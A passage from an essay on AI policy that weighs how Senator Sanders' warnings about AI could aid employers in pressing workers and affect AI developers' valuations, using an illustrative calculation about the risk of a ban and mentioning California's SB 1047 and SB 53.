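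His warnings could also help employers. Suppose a company tells its call center workers that AI will soon be able to do their jobs, and that they should accept a pay cut. If the workers have heard the same prediction from a senator they trust, they may be more likely to agree, even if the software isn't good enough to replace them. The same risk applies to Lovely's book-length argument that companies are trying to build something that makes workers unnecessary.

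A developer has to weigh these benefits against the chance that Sanders gets his way. Suppose his campaign adds 2 percent to a developer's value by persuading investors that AI is more powerful than they had thought. Suppose also that a ban would make the company worthless, and that investors had previously ignored that possibility. If the campaign raises the chance of a ban by *p*, the company's new value is 1.02 × (1 − *p*) times the old one, which is a loss if *p* is greater than 0.02 ÷ 1.02, or just under 2 percent.

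On these invented numbers, Sanders hurts the developer if he makes a ban even two percentage points more likely, and helps it if he makes almost no difference. His bill is unlikely to pass Congress, so the second possibility isn't absurd. A hype critic could fairly object that a frightening bill with no chance of passing only gives the companies publicity.

But even a failed bill can work against the industry. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, then signed SB 53 a year later.
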